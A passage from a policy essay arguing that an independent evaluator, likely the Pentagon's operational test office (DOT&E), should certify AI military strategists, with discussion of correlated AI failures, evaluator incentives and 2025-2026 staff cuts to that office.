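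One answer is that human errors are more varied. If two generals each have an independent 5% chance of a hidden weakness that would lose a campaign, the chance that both have one is 0.25%. For two copies of an AI with the same 5% chance, it is 5%, because the copies share any weakness. Human errors are also more familiar. Armies have long experience of vain, exhausted and overconfident generals, and know to give them a frank chief of staff or replace them. Nobody had similar experience with the Go program KataGo, which lost to an adversarial program that amateurs could beat.

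This answer has limits because generals who attend the same college can share a mistake, as did the American officers who expected battleships to decide the Pacific war. Evaluators can also become more familiar with an AI's errors by looking for them. The comparison with generals does justify accepting some opacity, but it doesn't reduce the number of trials needed to show that catastrophes are rare.

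### Who should sign

The same weights show why the evaluator should be independent. If a test office would pass 90% of good AI strategists and 10% of bad ones, its approval would multiply the odds that a system is good by 9. If a developer would announce success for 99% of its good systems and 80% of its bad ones, its announcement would multiply those odds by only about 1.2.

The command that wants to use the AI isn't neutral either, especially if it has spent years on the project or is losing a war. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon weapons buying, argued that programme managers and builders may not admit a test was inadequate, so an outside tester is needed to "keep people honest".

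*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* separates judging the evidence from deciding whether to field a system, which also depends on need, cost and schedule. For an AI strategist, an independent evaluator could sign a statement of its likely success rate and chance of catastrophe. The government would decide how bad a catastrophe would be and sign the decision to use the plan. The commander would sign the register of what he or she doesn't understand. With separate signatures, a government desperate for a new plan can accept more risk, but it has to do so openly and can't ask the evaluator to report a lower risk.

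The approval should also expire when the AI, the enemy's weapons or the mission changes. CSET recommends that units using AI to support decisions be certified regularly and document the AI's flaws and their own mistakes.

In the United States, the obvious evaluator is the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over inadequately tested weapons, including the M16 rifle, which jammed in Vietnam. The director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress.

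In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that its authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30; 106 had been filled before the cut. Hegseth said the office had redundant functions the law didn't require, and the changes would save $300 million a year.

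Some posts have since returned. The breakdown in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, adds up to 45 authorised posts by January 2026. The office also reduced the programmes it oversees from 265 to 173, but that still leaves almost four per authorised post, compared with about two before the staff cuts. GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

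The order also ended support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that manages the Pentagon's test data. In a letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross cite GAO's finding that officers couldn't use this data for about two months. They add that a 2026 defence law requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for 2027.

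Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes lawmakers' demands for an explanation after the office removed all its public reports from its website. The Pentagon told Responsible Statecraft that enemies could use AI to combine unclassified details into profiles of American weaknesses. That risk is real, but if Congress and the public don't see even a summary, they have little way to tell whether the evaluator is still independent.

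Carroll Quade, acting director of the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), wrote in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that the office had kept its objectivity and independence. The office also plans to overhaul the test manuals and make more use of data from contractors' own tests. Such data could save time, but evaluators of an AI strategist should rerun a sample of the contractor's trials before giving the other results much weight.

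The manuals for testing military AI need work. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires operational tests to use data that developers never see and to evaluate how well people can interpret the system's decisions. But it doesn't apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, the method used to train the Stratego and Generals.io champions. An AI strategist would almost certainly use generative AI, reinforcement learning, or both.

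The test office is still the best candidate to sign, because it is legally independent and can report directly to Congress. It would first need a procedure for this kind of AI, as well as specialists in wargaming, simulation and machine learning. In January 2026 its air warfare section had six authorised posts, down from 14 before the cuts.
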